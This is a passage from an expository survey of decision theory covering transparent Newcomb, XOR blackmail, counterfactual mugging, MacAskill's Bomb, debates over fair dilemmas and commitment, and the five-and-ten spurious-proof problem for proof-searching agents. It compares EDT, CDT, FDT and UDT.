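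Followers of EDT would pay not to see the boxes. Blindfolded, they would be in the original Newcomb's problem, where EDT takes one box and expects $990,000. If the predictor knew about the blindfold before filling the boxes, they would pay up to $979,000 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent should expect to be harmed by accurate information. They also point out that many people who would take both boxes here would pay the driver in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker story, which has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on reaching the city. She is very good at detecting lies but has no way to collect the money afterwards. Once safely in the city, the traveller is in the same position as someone looking at a full box. If people's intuitions differ between the two stories, the difference is probably due to the gratitude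 owed to the driver or the sight of the cash, neither of which is part of the structure.

The exact wording of the predictor's rule matters. Suppose the predictor fills box B if it expects Emmy to take only that box, and the rule doesn't mention what she sees. If she plans to take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, any forecast will be wrong, so no perfect predictor could set up the game. Drescher avoids this problem by specifying which part of her policy determines whether the predictor fills the box.

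The choice of formal model can also matter. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) describes the problem as Newcomb's with both boxes transparent and finds that EDT takes only one box, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares find that it takes both. Such models can differ in how they treat a perfect predictor. If the predictor is perfect, seeing a full box and then taking both has probability zero, so EDT has no expected value to calculate for it.

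In the original problem, Emmy could assume that she was the person standing in the room. Here she is less sure. The thought "I see a full box, so I will take both" may be occurring in her head, or it may be a step in the predictor's forecast, with no full box anywhere. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, an FDT agent knows only that this is the procedure for responding to a full box, and that its body *may* be carrying it out. The dilemma removes the assumption that the environment responds only to what an agent does, and not to what the agent would have done after seeing something else.

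### XOR blackmail

EDT does well in Newcomb's problem, so we need another kind of case to show what, if anything, is wrong with it. Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an action because it would be a good sign, even though it does no good. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think he chose the wrong example. His example was Newcomb's problem, where FDT gives the same advice as EDT without managing any news.

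An older dilemma, the smoking lesion, was meant to serve this purpose. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple version of EDT therefore treats smoking as a bad sign, like the cat pictures, and advises against it. But the dilemma works only if the smoker does not know her own desires. If she can feel the urge to smoke, she already has that evidence of the lesion, and the act of smoking adds none. This reply is known as the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if everyone in her population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation to worry about. They recommend dropping the dilemma. It is badly designed because it removes the agent's knowledge of herself along with the assumption it was meant to test.

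XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015, avoids this fault. Emmy has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two"):

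- The house has no termites, and Emmy will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and Emmy will not pay on receiving the letter.

Emmy has just opened the letter, which explains this rule. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that the letter is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the sender did not put the termites there and is not threatening to do anything.

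EDT recommends paying. Given that she has the letter, there are certainly no termites if she pays, so she loses $1,000, and there certainly are termites if she refuses, so she loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the calculation comes out the same even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

Her policy, however, has no effect on the termites:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
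| **Policy of paying** | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| **Policy of refusing** | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. On average, a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000*t* dollars, and a policy of paying costs 1,000,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*) dollars. At a 1 per cent chance of termites, that is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) points out that the extra $990 changes only the circumstances in which the letter comes.

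The predictor writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when theirs are infested. A survey of recipients would therefore find that payers had lost $1,000 each and refusers $1,000,000 each. This makes paying tempting, but the survey compares people in different situations.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they differ on what would have happened if Emmy had paid. Suppose she refuses and the house turns out to have termites. According to CDT, if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, so the perfect predictor would have been wrong. According to FDT, she would not have received the letter at all. CDT's advice is right, but it relies on a scenario that the rules of the dilemma exclude.

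In transparent Newcomb, the predictor decides both what Emmy sees and whether she gets the million, while in XOR blackmail it decides only what she sees. This difference isolates the assumption that a correlation between an agent's action and the world shows what the action can bring about. The assumption is safe for an agent outside its environment, because nothing else in the model determines its actions. For Emmy, a correlation may reflect something she controls, such as the contents of box B on FDT's account, or only how someone chose what to show her. EDT treats both kinds of correlation as reasons to act, and CDT treats neither kind as a reason.

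### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, Emmy can reason that if she were someone who took both boxes, she probably wouldn't be looking at a full one. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents a case in which no one can make this kind of argument.

Omega is the usual name in this literature for a completely reliable and honest predictor. Omega tells Emmy that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails.

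Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\$10{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\$100) = \$4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs Emmy $100 for certain and brings her nothing. CDT tells her to refuse because paying has no good effects. EDT tells her to refuse because, given that the coin landed tails, she is better off with the $100 than without it. UDT tells her to pay, since that is what she would have committed herself to before the toss. Omega does not have to be perfect for this. If it forecasts her response correctly with probability *p*, the policy of paying is better whenever *p* is above 0.505.

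Nesov rules out most of the easy reasons for paying. Emmy hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not commit to paying in advance. She will never meet Omega again, so she cannot be paying to build a reputation. Someone who believes that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world might pay to benefit a version of themselves that saw heads, so Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches. The only reason left is the value that paying had before she knew how the coin landed.

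Readers tested the dilemma by putting some of these features back. One commenter said that paying would seem much less strange in a repeated game, which is true, but that is a different game. Another proposed a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose Emmy will meet No-mega with probability *n* and otherwise meet Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − *n*) dollars on average and a policy of refusing 10,000*n*, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33. Others replied that the dilemma stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair defence, but the No-mega example still shows that the advice to pay depends heavily on what Emmy believed before she learned anything, including how likely she thought such beings were.

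Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game without Omega that they regard as equivalent. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs reward him for stating what he believes. They play only once, and Bob cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

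Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she would have lost a dollar if she had drawn a high one. Her average loss under that policy is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. So to keep Bob from knowing when her card is high, she must also hide her low cards, even though showing this one would save her 25 cents.

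Both games cast doubt on the assumption that an agent should always act on everything it has learned. A dualistic agent loses nothing by using all its information, because nobody rewards or punishes it for how it would have acted on different information. Under UDT, Emmy still knows that the coin landed tails, but she sets that knowledge aside when she chooses.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that we stop treating this as a matter of rational choice. It suggests that the reason to pay is something like "cooperating with your past self", a separate consideration that leads to the same recommendations and sounds less absurd. A commenter on the post objected that this gives up too early on the question of what "rational" means. The proposal also has to explain why Emmy owes anything to a past self who had never heard of Omega and made no commitment,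 but would have promised to pay if asked.

### Sorting the theories along three axes

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, discussed cases like these with Demski, Garrabrant and Bensinger. In the conversation, *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant sorts decision theories by three choices. An agent can think of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object. It can evaluate its options with counterfactuals, as CDT does, or conditional probabilities, as EDT does. And it can update on what it has observed or choose using the beliefs it held beforehand.

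Demski thought that the choice between algorithm and physical object combined two separate ideas. One is that an agent should choose as if it controlled all its instances, meaning every place where its decision is computed. The other is that it should choose a whole policy. Someone can accept the first idea, and so take one box in Newcomb's problem, but still be baffled by transparent Newcomb. Demski recalled that this was once common on LessWrong. He also objected to saying that an agent evaluates different algorithms, because it controls its policy but cannot change its whole algorithm. His version has three options on this axis and two on each of the other two, giving twelve combinations.

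| Axis | Options | Dilemmas that bring out the difference |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | An action for one instance; an action for all its instances; a policy | Newcomb's problem; transparent Newcomb |
| How it evaluates the options | Conditionals; counterfactuals | XOR blackmail, if the agent updates |
| What information it uses | Everything it has observed; only its earlier beliefs | Counterfactual mugging |

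Standard CDT chooses an action for one instance, uses counterfactuals and updates on its observations. EDT differs only in using conditionals. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its own action is evidence about the predictor's model, so a defender of CDT may think that EDT confuses evidence with control. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010, before FDT. It seems to Demski to choose policies but still update, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski gave this example when Carlsmith asked for a case that separates choosing policies from ignoring observations.

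XOR blackmail depends on two of the axes. EDT pays if it updates on the letter before comparing actions. But if it compares policies using its beliefs from before the letter arrived, the probability of termites is *t* whether the policy is to pay or to refuse, so it refuses. The mistake therefore comes from combining conditionals with updating.

FDT is harder to place. Demski described it as a general framework that may or may not include updating. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky and Soares had meant it to exclude updating and to leave open the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals. He thought they had explained it with counterfactuals because these were easier to present to philosophers. He also reported that Soares remembered Dai not endorsing this emphasis on counterfactuals.

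### Where Demski and Garrabrant disagree

Garrabrant thought it was easy to find cases where EDT and CDT differ if both update, such as XOR blackmail. If neither updates, he thought they differ only when the agent's reasoning departs from ideal probability theory in some odd way, because an ideal reasoner can use the tickle defence. He called EDT "obviously philosophically correct" and CDT an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions. But embedded agents are never in ideal conditions, and he thought CDT's structure was better suited to getting the right answer despite bad reasoning. He also suspected that the choice between the two theories might stop making sense once an agent identified with its algorithm in the right way.

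Demski thought that EDT and CDT differ less often than people suppose, even when both update. He said that they agree about the smoking lesion, and that one needs Troll Bridge, a dilemma about an agent that reasons about proofs of its own behaviour, to make them really differ. He argued that if an EDT agent faces Newcomb's problem many times, and the predictor can predict the agent's choice better than the agent can, the agent will learn this and take one box. A CDT agent that learns about causes by experiment may do the same, because no experiment it can run will show that its choice has no effect on the box. Demski admitted that this relies on a contentious view of how CDT agents learn.

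If the predictor knows no more than the agent does, Demski expects EDT to learn to take both boxes. By the time the agent acts, it already knows what it will do, so it learns nothing more about the predictor from its action. The calculation behind the 0.5005 threshold assumes that Emmy's choice is her only evidence about her own character. If she knows herself as well as the predictor knows her, the chance that box B is full is the same whichever choice she considers, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. EDT may therefore take both boxes even when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

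The two also disagree about what an ideal reasoner is. Garrabrant was inclined to think that EDT without updating is correct for an ideal reasoner, and that an embedded agent can cause a catastrophe by pretending to be one. Demski called this "Scott's Paradox", after Garrabrant's first name, and took it as a sign that the ideal was badly chosen. He said a true ideal of rationality should be a sound guide for agents that really exist. His example was the logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that has proven guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer. Garrabrant doubted that any ideal for embedded agents would come close to the standard of ordinary probability theory. Demski's demand seems to fit their shared project better, but so far he has only one example of such an ideal, and it covers how to form beliefs without settling how to choose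 actions.

Garrabrant reported a general consensus around MIRI and LessWrong that agents should choose by their earlier beliefs rather than their updated ones, though some people might prefer to build tools that do not. Demski considered the matter open, and at times has thought that this approach is doomed and that researchers will have to find another reason to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that chooses by its earlier beliefs needs to know which ones to use and how much of its later knowledge to ignore. Demski wondered whether a realistic embedded agent has a starting set of beliefs at all, or only "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states".

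## Checking whether a dilemma is a fair test

Followers of CDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, while others leave with $1 million. This counts against CDT only if the dilemma is a fair test, and the standard defence of CDT is that it isn't. James Joyce argued in 1999 that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that we shouldn't think less of a rational agent who ends up in such a situation.

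### Paying for a choice or for a way of choosing

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that anyone can invent a dilemma that favours a bad theory. Their example is alphabetical decision theory, which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If its followers can burn a hundred-dollar bill or keep it, they burn it. If a reliable predictor gave a million dollars to everyone who follows this rule and fined everyone else, the rule's followers would do best, but that wouldn't be evidence that people should choose alphabetically.

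They call a dilemma unfair when it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures. In a fair dilemma, the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, not on the algorithm behind the choice. We can check this by replacing the agent with one that makes the same choices for other reasons. Someone who picks an apple over a pear because she likes apples makes the same choice as the alphabetical agent, but she still pays the fine. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT and FDT take one box for different reasons, and both get the million. Someone who took one box because she disliked the colour of box A would get it too, provided the predictor could foresee her choice.

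A defender of CDT might reply that Emmy has no more control over her choice than over which algorithm she runs. This is hard to deny for a deterministic program, because the algorithm fixes the output. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that having no control over one's procedure is very different from having no control over one's actions. Their distinction is still useful for testing theories, because many algorithms lead to the same choice, and in a fair dilemma an agent running any of them gets the reward.

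They also think that the claim that a dilemma rewards irrationality needs independent support. We can dismiss the one success of alphabetical decision theory because it gives bad advice nearly everywhere else, and critics of EDT can point to XOR blackmail. But if a theory's only known fault is that it takes one box, calling it irrational assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Critics of FDT therefore need a separate case in which it gives bad advice. William MacAskill's Bomb, described below, is meant to be one.

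Two different fair dilemmas can also look alike. Gibbard and Harper showed in 1978 that, with some renaming, the same probabilities describe Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. This suggests that anyone who takes one box should also give up smoking. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other makes her give up smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it makes the predictor likely to fill box B, and rejects the second because it doesn't improve her chance of survival. The shared probabilities leave out the fact that the predictor responds to what she is going to do, while the lesion does not.

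Real environments need not be fair. Someone who can read AI systems' code could switch off every system that doesn't use CDT. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a post from July 2026, explains that theorists assume fairness because they could prove very little without it, whether or not actual environments are fair. We can therefore conclude little from a result about fair dilemmas about an agent whose environment rewards particular algorithms.

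### Demski's requirement

Demski proposed another check while discussing Bomb. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He calls this the construction, and he judges agents by how well they handle all of it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the construction includes the coin toss and Omega's forecast, and Emmy's conversation with Omega after tails is only one possible outcome.

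The requirement exposes dilemmas that could never arise, such as the version of transparent Newcomb in which Emmy can falsify any forecast. It also supplies the probability of each situation an agent might face, which a description of a single situation leaves out.

A way of setting up a dilemma sometimes works for most agents but fails for followers of one theory. Suppose a perfect predictor threatens only people who will pay. Under this setup, someone committed to refusing never faces a threat. Demski thinks this can count in a theory's favour, because its followers have made a bad situation impossible.

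### Bomb

Emmy is the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100 and Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take Right. If it had predicted that she would take Left, it would have put nothing in that box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>) cases.

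MacAskill's original also includes a note from the predictor announcing its forecast. If Emmy resolved to do the opposite of that forecast, no honest note could be correct, so no predictor could have the stated error rate with her. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* fixes this by removing the note and making the boxes transparent. The predictor now forecasts what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left and pays nothing.

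| Her policy on seeing a bomb | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | No bomb; she pays nothing | Bomb; she dies |
| **Take Right** | Bomb; she pays $100 | No bomb; she pays nothing |

Let *D* be the loss in dollars that Emmy would consider as bad as her death. Before the forecast, a policy of taking Left costs her 10<sup>−24</sup>*D* on average, and a policy of taking Right costs 100(1 − 10<sup>−24</sup>). Taking Left is the better policy when

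$$D \;<\; 100\,(10^{24}-1) \;\approx\; 10^{26}$$

At its present size, the world economy would take roughly a trillion years to produce $10<sup>26</sup>. If Emmy values her life at a billion dollars, the policy of taking Left costs her on average a millionth of a billionth of a dollar, compared with almost $100 for the other policy. People accept far greater risks of death when they drive across town to save $100.

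FDT therefore recommends taking Left, even when Emmy can see the bomb. CDT and EDT recommend Right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill stresses that she would be choosing Left knowing that it will kill her. He bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each action will bring should choose the action with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

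Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. He thinks the theory is wrong, but in *On Functional Decision Theory* he treats why it has trouble gaining support in academic philosophy as a separate question. Schmied reports that Schwarz has called the theory's advice "insane".

Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet foolish. Those odds are part of the dilemma's setup. MacAskill can answer that Emmy, unlike the gambler, has not lost yet and can still take the other box.

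Other replies are direct objections to Guaranteed Payoffs. One is that the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker story violates it by paying the driver, as many people think he should. In a less dramatic example from a MIRI employee, a good predictor offers Emmy a bet on a fair coin, which would win her $2 or lose her $1. Nothing forces her to pay if she loses, but if she wins, the predictor will pay only if it expects that she would have paid after losing. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = 50 cents on average, and a policy of backing out is worth nothing. Yet under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should keep her dollar once she has lost.

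Another defence applies if the predictor simulated Emmy looking at a bomb. The Emmy who sees the bomb may then be the simulation, and by taking Left she saves the real Emmy $100. One commenter objected that this assumes she cares about her copies, because if she cares only about herself, saving someone else $100 is no reason to risk burning. The commenter thought this was a problem for a decision theory meant for humans, but not for one meant for AI systems, because designers have no reason to make AI systems selfish in this way.

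The repaired Bomb passes both checks. Its payoffs depend only on Emmy's policy, and the construction can put any agent into the game, though it rarely shows a bomb to someone who would take Left. The two sides also agree on the calculation. MacAskill can accept that Emmy would have been wise, before the forecast, to adopt a policy of taking Left, and still deny that this gives her a reason to take Left now.

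The extreme numbers may still distort people's intuitions. Schmied remarks that anyone who really faced this choice should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad. Suppose Emmy thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everyone. The policy of taking Left is then better only if she values her life at less than about $100 million. If she values it at a billion dollars, even UDT would recommend taking Right. So some of the horror at FDT's recommendation may come from a sensible refusal to believe in an error rate of 10<sup>−24</sup>. A fairer test of MacAskill's principle is whether it still seems compelling in the coin bet, where the probabilities are ordinary and nobody dies.

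### Is rationality about winning?

FDT's supporters often say that rationality is about winning. Yudkowsky and Soares measure theories by "utility achieved", the average utility they expect an agent to get if it faces the dilemma repeatedly. This measure looks more neutral than dominance because each theory defines dominance in its own way.

But an average has to be taken over some group of people, and the choice of group can decide who wins. Here are the average winnings in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time:

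| People compared | Those who took only box B | Those who took both |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who played | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those whose box B was full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those whose box B was empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Someone who takes one box will cite the top row. A defender of CDT will prefer the other two, for the same reason that a fair drug trial compares patients who were equally ill at the start. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that CDT and EDT lack a common measure of performance. The table shows why, since people who disagree about what to do also disagree about which comparison counts.

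With a perfect predictor, nobody takes both boxes when box B is full, and nobody takes only box B when it is empty. A defender of CDT therefore has to compare how well actual people did with how well people who don't exist would have done. This makes the comparison harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that the top row is the right one.

Supporters of FDT also have to reject some ways of measuring performance. In XOR blackmail, FDT does well only if the average includes everyone who heard the termite rumour, not just those who received the letter. In Bomb, people who take Left do worse than people who take Right among those who see a bomb, but better among all who play. Each side can therefore claim better results, depending on who is counted. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill accepts the spirit of judging theories by performance but finds the idea underspecified,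 and he argues that FDT does very badly on any way of making it precise.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni make the general argument that we can't choose a decision theory by asking which one performs best. The question at issue is what it means to perform better under uncertainty, and any measure of success already assumes part of the answer.

Demski's requirement is not fully neutral either, because he scores agents on the whole construction, starting before the forecast, which is also where UDT evaluates policies. He acknowledges that the prior probabilities matter most under FDT, but don't matter under CDT and EDT once the agent has observed her situation. A supporter of CDT could use the requirement to reject impossible stories without agreeing to score agents from before the forecast.

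The slogan is more useful to someone who designs agents before the predictor acts, because even CDT then uses the average over everyone who plays. Comparing winnings also counts against a theory that does worse in every row, as alphabetical decision theory does when it burns the money. The slogan needs a further argument for one of the rows if it is meant as a claim about what makes a choice rational.

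DiGiovanni has since argued that a strong intuition about what to do in a dilemma can only help us find a reason for doing it, which we then have to assess separately. In the twin dilemma, for example, the urge to cooperate might come from the idea that evidence is what matters, or that a decision-maker can in some sense bring about what her copy does. He objects to adopting the view that "I am an algorithm" just because it implies that one should cooperate. In Bomb, the candidate reason is that one should prefer an action that is certain to have better consequences. DiGiovanni finds that principle very intuitive, and its appeal supports MacAskill's case more than the image of the flames does.

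### Commitment and metaphysics

Schmied wrote two posts in July 2026 about why the debate has stalled. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* starts from the shared view that it can help to bind oneself before a predictor acts. Schmied extends this to a "great commitment", a resolution always to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self. On this account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how we should make our future selves act irrationally. Schmied has called it "basically just a different framing for updatelessness".

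Philosophers also debate whether a rational person can stick to a plan they would now prefer to abandon. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that they can. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider the plan, and others that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to a choice against one's preferences. These philosophers try to show that keeping the commitment is rational, a claim that Schmied's version gives up.

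If we accept Schmied's proposal, Bomb is no longer a counterexample to anything, because taking Right can be rational even if Emmy should have made herself into someone who takes Left. Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging would then be evidence that agents gain by binding themselves, not that our concept of rational choice is mistaken. The twin dilemma would remain important, because Schmied thinks cooperation between similar agents depends on using the right counterfactuals, which a commitment does not provide.

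In a comment on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai wrote that he thought the proposal gave up too early on the meaning of "rational". Settling that meaning matters more to him than making the theory's recommendations easier to accept, partly because he has little idea what concrete recommendations it makes. Until we have ruled out an account on which we should simply be rational at all times, he doesn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments, and that the proposal was mainly a way to start conversations with sceptics.

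In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied turns to a case that leaves no time for commitment. Someone has just switched on an AI system, and it immediately faces a blackmailer. The blackmailer, a near-perfect predictor, demands $100 and would not have made the threat without expecting payment. FDT recommends refusing. Supporters point out that refusers do better, but Schmied replies that this shows only why it would have been good to be a refuser already. To explain why this system should refuse now, they need some claim about what exists:

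- Other branches of reality exist, and a disposition to refuse prevents the threat there.
- Refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- The system may be an abstract computation whose output determines what happens in the physical world.

Schmied is sympathetic to all three and objects only to people leaving them unstated. The two posts belong to a sequence, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, whose third part argues that the necessary metaphysics is true.

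If Schmied is right, this kind of dilemma supports only a conditional conclusion. Bomb might show that Emmy should take Left if other branches are real, or if she is her algorithm. Someone who rejects those claims can reject the conclusion without making a mistake about decisions.

Several commenters denied that FDT needs any such claim. One said that a person with ordinary views about reality could count an action as good when it belongs to the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked in what sense refusing is the winning strategy for a system that already faces the threat, which brings back the problem of choosing a scoreboard. Another commenter pointed out that an agent using CDT in a deterministic world also compares actions she will never take, and nobody thinks this commits CDT to those actions being real. Schmied replied that an agent using CDT never has to suppose that her own present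 situation might be impossible. That difference is real, but it may only concern how the theories evaluate options, not what exists.

Dai replied that he had been open about UDT's metaphysics in his first post on it. There he described the agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures, and suggested that a general theory should by default allow for all mathematical structures being real. He agreed that the presentation of FDT had played this down. In an earlier remark that Schmied quotes, Dai said MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as evidence that decision theory is "more deeply puzzling than anyone had previously realized".

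Dai also doubts that the metaphysics can cover every dilemma. If Omega tosses a coin, it at least makes sense to say that a world where it landed heads is as real as this one. But if Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead, a world where that digit is different contradicts itself, and he sees no sense in saying that such a world exists. Schmied suggested that an agent who hasn't checked the digit could suppose she is mistaken about it, so she would never have to treat an impossible world as real. Another commenter objected that this requires her to reason incorrectly, and that nobody knows how to build an agent that does so only where it should.

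## Tracing a failure to reasoning about actions not taken

An agent may have to reason about an impossible world even in a problem without Omega, a coin or a digit of pi. The five-and-ten problem, in which Emmy chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, is an example. Nobody has predicted her choice, and she has no copies. The only complication is that she can reason about her own source code, so she may be able to work out what she will do before she does it. The problem's simplicity makes it easier to find out what goes wrong.

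LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the mistake. Emmy, choosing between $5 and $10, supposes that she takes the $5. She knows that she always takes the most money, so on that supposition $5 must be more than $10. She therefore takes the $5. No sane person reasons like this, but a formally specified agent can reach the same conclusion by valid steps.

### An agent that searches for proofs

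Suppose Emmy is a short program, and so is her environment. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant use, *A* is the bill she takes and *U* is what she gets. The environment returns *U* = 10 if *A* = 10, and *U* = 5 if *A* = 5. Emmy's program spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\text{ and }\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If she finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. Each program can refer to the other's code, and Emmy's proofs start from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which are strong enough to reason about what programs do.

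If she searches for long enough, she always takes the $5. We would instead expect her search to fail and her to take the $10 by default, because the sentence that describes the game has *x* = 5 and *y* = 10.

One reason is that the arrow stands for a material conditional, so "*P* → *Q*" is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false. If *P* is false, the conditional is true whatever *Q* is. For example, "if Paris is in Spain, then Emmy is a billionaire" is true, or "vacuously true" in logicians' terms, because Paris is not in Spain.

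The other reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. We might expect a good system of axioms to vouch for its own proofs, in the sense that for any sentence *P* it could prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". According to Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

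Someone who wants to prove *P* can therefore start by assuming that a proof of *P* exists. If *P* follows from that assumption, then *P* is provable without it.

### How Emmy proves that the $10 is worthless

Let *P* be the sentence "if Emmy takes the $5, she gets $5, and if she takes the $10, she gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then Emmy's search will find a proof with *x* greater than *y*, so she takes the $5.
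3. The environment pays her $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. Because she takes the $5, "Emmy takes the $10" is false. "If she takes the $10, she gets $0" is therefore vacuously true, and so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
6. Emmy's axioms are strong enough to prove everything up to this point. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable without the supposition.
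7. Emmy finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it is valid. *P* is true because Emmy takes the $5, gets $5 and never takes the $10. More thinking would not help her, since with a short search she would have found no proof and taken the $10.

The mistake is in how Emmy's program uses the conditional about the $10. "If she takes the $10, she gets $0" is true only because she won't take it, and "if she takes the $10, she gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. To choose well, she needs a counterfactual about what she would get if she took the $10. The environment's program shows that she would get $10. But her rule for choosing compares *x* with *y*, and *y* comes from a material conditional. The inference about the $10 in step 4 is logically valid, but the rule wrongly uses its conclusion as the amount she would get by taking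 the $10.

Vladimir Slepnev had proposed agents of roughly this kind as models of UDT. Benja Fallenstein noticed that spurious proofs could mislead them, and in March 2012 Slepnev described a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from a malicious proof searcher, checks that it is valid and acts on it.

### Which agents make this mistake

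Emmy takes the $5 if she finds a proof and the $10 by default, so her program may look rigged. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider a more even-handed agent. It searches for a proof that covers the outcomes of taking either bill, checking shorter proofs first, and takes the bill with the better outcome according to the first proof it finds. In the simple environment it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are also short, and they get barely any longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. If we replace the environment with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the agent will find a spurious proof first.

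Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, argues that this failure can affect maximisers but not satisficers. A satisficer only needs an outcome that is good enough. If its goal is to get at least $7, it looks for an action that provably leads to $7 or more, then takes that action. The conditional it relies on is about an action it takes, so it can't be vacuous. A maximiser has to compare actions, so it relies on conditionals about actions it won't take, which can be vacuous.

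The problem arises as soon as an agent compares what it does with something it doesn't do, even if it isn't trying to prove that its action is the best one available. Real agents can rarely prove that, so Fallenstein considers the "meliorizer", which abandons a fallback action only if it can prove that another action is better. The meliorizer fails in the same way as a maximiser. If its fallback is to take the $10, it can prove that the fallback would yield $1 and take the $5 instead. The proof's conclusion is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.

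In the discussion of *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, Chris Leong argued that the problem is narrower than this. He blamed researchers' attempt to use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual "if" so that they can reuse systems built for proofs, and he expected almost any other design to avoid the bug. Jessica Taylor, who has worked at MIRI, replied that EDT also runs into difficulty, even though it doesn't need proofs. Leong accepted that the problem was broader than he had realised, but still thought it was hard only for designs with a particular weakness.

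### Taylor on EDT and CDT

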